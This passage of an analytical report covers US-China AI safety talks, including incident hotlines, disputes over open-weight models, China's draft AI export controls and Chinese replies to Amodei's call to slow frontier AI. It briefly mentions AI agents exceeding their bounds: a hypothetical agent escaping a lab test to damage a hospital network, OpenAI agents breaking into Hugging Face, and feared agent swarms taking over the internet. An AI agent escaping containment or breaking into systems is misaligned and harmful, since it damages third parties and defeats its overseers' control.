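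The case for such a channel is strong. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in a Chinese laboratory and damaged an American hospital network. American officials might think this was a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt call from Beijing could explain what had happened and help both sides contain it. Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He thought it could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed for AI crises, and that it could work without strategic trust as long as both admitted they were vulnerable.

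A hotline doesn't help if nobody answers it, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, so that officials get used to talking before a crisis. They would model the meetings on the arrangement through which the two countries' armed forces already discuss safety at sea.

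Companies will often know about an incident before their governments do, but the proposal as described so far doesn't include them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an open model from Zhipu helped contain the attack, according to Xiao. Finding that help through a channel that linked only the Treasury and a vice premier's office would have been slow.

### Chinese hopes and doubts

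Many Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted the official talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this at Davos in January 2026. Before the Beijing summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

Sun wants to build on the Lima statement in two ways. Other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, could adopt it, and China and the United States could work out which uses of AI are too risky at each step of a nuclear decision. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because AI may bring benefits there. Identifying the risky uses seems the most practical next step, since a president who keeps the final decision can still receive a false warning from a machine.

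Cai is more guarded. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China*, she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States had defined alone. She also doesn't want safety to become an excuse for restricting open models or scientific exchange, and insists that developing countries should have a say.

By September, Xiao was worried that sanctions and accusations would spoil the talks. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the output of a rival's model. China called the charge groundless. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, but American officials imposed some just before the one in Shenzhen.

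Xiao also criticised her own government, which is less common. She wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, so Americans were choosing most of the topics. Her own list of topics begins with misuse by criminals and terrorists, followed by failures of advanced systems. She expects wider social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs, to be the least sensitive subject. She added that scientists need to be able to meet without fearing that meeting will make future travel harder.

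Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, has a similar worry about how the meetings will go. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

### Experts without authority, officials without experts

Even a friendly meeting may achieve nothing if the participants can't carry out what they agree. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because the people who know how to test AI models are not the people with power. Xiao uses the same phrase.

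Bessent leads the talks for the United States because they grew out of trade negotiations, but his small Treasury staff has little background in AI. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has that expertise, but it needs companies' consent to test their models and has no say over whether they release them. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

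China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they can't give orders to the CAC, the security services or the army. The foreign ministry relies on outside scholars, such as those in Xue's institute, for technical advice. The scholars and laboratories in CnAISDA know far more about frontier AI than the ministries do, but have no authority to negotiate. BAAI is on the American Entity List, which would also make its participation awkward. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation, which would be a sign that Beijing wants a technical discussion.

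This account differs a little from Carnegie's, in which the Americans did send technical experts to Geneva. But a few knowledgeable delegates are not much help if no agency at home is responsible for following up. If the two governments agreed to check every new model before its release for the ability to help someone make biological weapons, CAISI would have to ask American companies for permission to test, and Chinese diplomats would have to persuade several agencies more powerful than their own to impose the tests.

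Asia Society acknowledges that mistrust would make such an agreement difficult even with perfect institutions. Still, the institutional gap helps explain what the two governments have achieved so far, because a president can declare that humans will decide on nuclear strikes without any agency having to examine an AI model.

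## What divides Chinese and foreign experts

Chinese and foreign experts disagree mainly about whether developers should publish their models' weights, whether anyone should slow down AI development, and how far countries can believe each other's statements about safety. None of these disputes splits the experts entirely by nationality.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. On 10 February, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio discussed open models on a panel in Paris. Fu said that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety flaws in time, according to CISS. She added that openness suits the Chinese belief that AI should benefit the people, and that she worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio replied that bad actors could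 misuse open models. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reports that he accepted that problems are easier to spot in a model like DeepSeek's than in OpenAI's closed ChatGPT.

The exchange was a little testy. Fu thanked Bengio for the *International AI Safety Report*, then called it "very, very long" and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which had more than 400 pages. CISS left the joke out of its summary and wrote that the report had received much attention in China.

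Both accepted that open weights help people who look for flaws and that they carry some risk, but they disagreed about which effect matters more. The answer depends on what the model can do. Fu's position was easy to defend when few models could help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, but it is harder to defend now that Zhipu has delayed a release because of its model's hacking ability.

Fu's argument also works better for ordinary software than for AI. A programmer who reads open-source code can find the faulty line, correct it and publish the correction. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, although outsiders can test the model, as the American and British institutes have done with Chinese ones. A larger problem is that a correction reaches only people who download the new version. Openness is therefore a good way to fix accidental flaws for users who want the corrected model,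 such as hospitals, but a poor way to deal with misuse, because criminals will keep the old one.

### Poorer countries and American suppliers

Chinese officials often present AI as something China shares with developing countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* finds promises of such sharing in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2025 AI+ plan and Xi's Shanghai speech. Releasing open weights is a cheap way to keep these promises. A clinic in Kenya could run a free model on its own computers, without paying for a subscription or sending patient records abroad.

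This works best with small models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware, which a clinic is unlikely to own. The offer may also come with conditions. The Chinese academic Zhang Huibin calls the models a "digital public good", but Jamestown finds Zhang's article more explicit about these conditions than official texts are.

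Open models also make their users less dependent on American companies. Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. These users benefit because nobody, including Washington and Beijing, can take back weights they have already downloaded, but they still depend on a Chinese company for the next model.

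Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Three days after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. American limits on chip sales, which were meant to hold Chinese companies back, probably contribute to such shortages and so may have made open release more attractive to them.

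Americans disagree about open weights as well. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns its money mostly from closed models, so he has a financial interest in the debate. Hedlin wants the American government to make safer open models a national priority, because he argues that it will otherwise leave open models to China.

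### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to open weights is that the developer cannot undo a mistake, because it loses control of a model once it publishes it, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Hedlin adds that users can often easily remove a model's safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which how openly a model is released depends on the evidence that it is safe. A developer would assess each model and publish it only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer from critics, who now usually have to show that a release is dangerous.

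Many Chinese experts have moved towards a similar position since Paris. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement of April 2026, which identified open-weight releases as especially in need of delay. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan discussed open weights with Bengio at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai that July. Fu had mentioned the risks only in passing, but on 30 September Concordia AI devoted a newsletter to how China weighs them against the benefits, headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Concordia wants people to ask this question, so the headline alone is weak evidence of wider opinion. However, the framework Concordia wrote with Zhipu shows that at least one leading developer is willing to discuss limits.

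Tiered release still requires someone to decide which models are too dangerous. CNAS (2026) warns that without reliable tests some of these judgments will be wrong, and that a dangerous model wrongly judged safe would spread around the world. A cautious regulator could allow for such errors by setting the limit well below the level of real danger, but Chinese companies and their foreign users would resist this because it would also hold back many harmless models.

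### China's export controls of October 2026

Chinese regulators have begun to seek a say in which AI models are released abroad. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days later in Shanghai, Xi praised open source and called for human control of AI.

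On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 new entries in the prohibited section and 26 in the restricted section. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft targets advanced agents and top-ranked foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build products on, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

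The effect on a foreign user depends on how they access the model. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained the difference between selling a service and transferring technology. It said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their models for open release and overseas licensing. The table is based on the summary in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

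| How a foreigner uses the model | Treatment | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the company's website, app or programming interface | Outside the proposed controls | Yes |
| On servers abroad, if the model contains restricted technology | Within the proposed controls | Only if it controls the servers |
| By downloading published weights | DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for release | No |

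A start-up in São Paulo that pays to use DeepSeek online would therefore notice no change. If it wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers, the Chinese developer would probably need permission first.

The distinction between services and transfers makes sense for safety, because a company can check users and block attacks only on a service it runs. It equally suits a government that wants to keep valuable technology at home. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine management of technology trade and isn't directed at any country. A model's rank is an imperfect guide to its danger, since the best model for medical advice isn't necessarily the best at hacking. Registration will make open weights safer only if someone tests the models and can refuse to register them.

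Chinese opinion is divided on the AI export controls that China is considering. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter rules could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Developers will find it harder to sell to foreign customers who fear losing access to their products.

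Few observers expect the controls to end open release. Concordia's newsletter of 29 October called them "not the end of open weight", and Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it has the power to stop open releases but is not using it now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had predicted a closed Chinese system since DeepSeek's success, but open releases continued. The optimists have been right so far, since Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft and published its weights. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that government support had contributed substantially to the rise of open models and might not last, and the draft gives foreign users a concrete reason to plan for that possibility.

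### American calls for a slower pace

The second dispute became much sharper in 2026, when people who build advanced AI in the United States began to ask for a way to slow it down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

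On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. Developers would go on training models under his plan, but would take enough time to make each one safe:

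- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), but many American politicians did not. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

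Chinese readers immediately noticed a difficulty in Amodei's essay. He wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He presumably thinks American companies can risk slowing down only while they are well ahead. From Beijing's perspective, he seems to be asking China to cooperate while staying behind permanently.

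The size of the American lead makes this difficulty worse. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but the best Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking ability. If the overall gap is similar, American companies that slowed down by a year would lose their lead unless chip controls held China back much further or China slowed down too. His plan therefore seems to depend on Chinese cooperation, which he treats as its last step.

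### The Chinese replies

The foreign ministry gave the mildest official answer. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" disguised as concern for safety.

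The newspaper followed its editorial with comments from three researchers, quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots and other machines at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

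People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the same argument to the party newspaper's foreign readers. Amodei's own text gives the suspicion some basis, since he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the same companies were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. That is a fair complaint about their conduct but weak evidence that they were insincere, because a company that feels trapped in a race would keep competing while asking for a rule that binds everyone.

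Some state media criticism would apply whatever Americans did. In another Global Times report, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts say that supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown both aim to contain China. Both camps do keep bringing up China, but if both positions count as containment, nothing an American says about AI could be evidence against the experts' claim.

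Chinese technical experts still agree with much of Amodei's diagnosis. Xue and TC260 both warn of self-improving AI, and Zeng Yi wants safety to come before speed. They reached these views independently of Amodei's essay, so their warnings aren't support for his plan, but they suggest the two sides disagree more about the terms of a slowdown than about the danger. Neither Xue nor TC260 has proposed that China slow down while the United States withholds its chips. They might find it easier to accept the July statement, in which American employees called for an international effort and didn't mention keeping China behind. No version of the plan would satisfy someone like Huawei's Eric Xu, who suggested speeding up first.

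### Containment and model theft

Chinese suspicion of safety talk began long before Amodei's essay. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and put BAAI on its Entity List in 2025. Graylin and colleagues report that foreign visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference heard more complaints about export controls and Entity List designations than about tariffs. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society expressed the Chinese concern about cooperating on frontier safety while losing access to advanced computing when she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

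Americans who argue for distrust point partly to distillation, which means training a model on a rival's output and is much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. In September 2026, agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distillation and called their efforts "aggressive, malicious". China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies commonly use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

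Both statements can be true. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the technique is not theft in itself. The dispute is about whether the original's developer gave permission and whether the copying was concealed. Distillation also matters for safety, because the copy may gain much of the original's ability without the safeguards its developer added. A safety researcher could raise that problem without taking a position on who owns the original model's answers.

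Americans also worry about Chinese models themselves. Some fear that the models will send data to China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that it matters less who made a model than "who owns and operates" the server it runs on. An American company can largely avoid this risk by running a Chinese model on its own computers. That remedy doesn't address another fear, that criminals will run the same weights on their own computers.

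Some proposals in Washington would have the government issue security alerts about advanced Chinese models and set up a classified programme to test them by attacking them. Such tests could reveal serious flaws, but Chinese developers couldn't fix flaws that were kept secret. They also couldn't check whether an alert was a safety warning or a trade barrier. The alerts would be harder to dismiss if the government published at least the test methods and results.

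### What gets in the way of meeting

Export controls affect conversations as well as goods. Americans who want to talk to BAAI already have to worry about what counts as a technology transfer, and China's draft list could create the same worry for Chinese scientists. A scientist in Beijing, for example, would have to ask whether explaining how an advanced agent resists attack counts as an export.

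A related problem is the fear Xiao described that a meeting will make future trips harder. This fear probably affects young researchers most, because a refused visa does more harm to someone who needs to attend foreign conferences to build a career than to a famous professor.

Politics also limits what Chinese scientists can say in public. A scientist who publicly agreed with Amodei in mid-September would have contradicted two ministries and the party's newspapers in the same week. Silence at such a time is poor evidence of disagreement, and a quotation in the Global Times may reflect only part of the speaker's view. Xiao's criticism of Beijing earlier that month shows that some dissent is possible, at least on questions of method. Political censorship is harder to discuss, and a foreign scientist who insisted on raising it might not get another meeting.

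Because so few people take part, new travel limits on a handful of them could interrupt several joint projects at once. Foreigners who hear mainly from this group may also overestimate how widely Chinese developers share its worries.

Foreign politicians who believe that Chinese companies steal American models may see a technical seminar as another opportunity for theft. The concern has some basis, because CCID, a member of CnAISDA, serves the military industry. But, as the Singapore Consensus argues, experts can work together on many useful subjects without revealing how to build a better model.

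Even such limited exchange can prevent serious mistakes. An American official who knew only the Chinese ministries' replies to Amodei might conclude that China considers self-improving AI a marketing story. The official might then see no point in proposing a joint limit and strong reason to speed up American development. A colleague who had spent an afternoon with Xue would know that he also fears self-improving AI. Chinese officials could make a similar mistake by dismissing every American warning as a trade tactic, including one about a real flaw in a Chinese model. Private contact gives each side a better idea of which warnings to check, even if neither trusts the other's motives.
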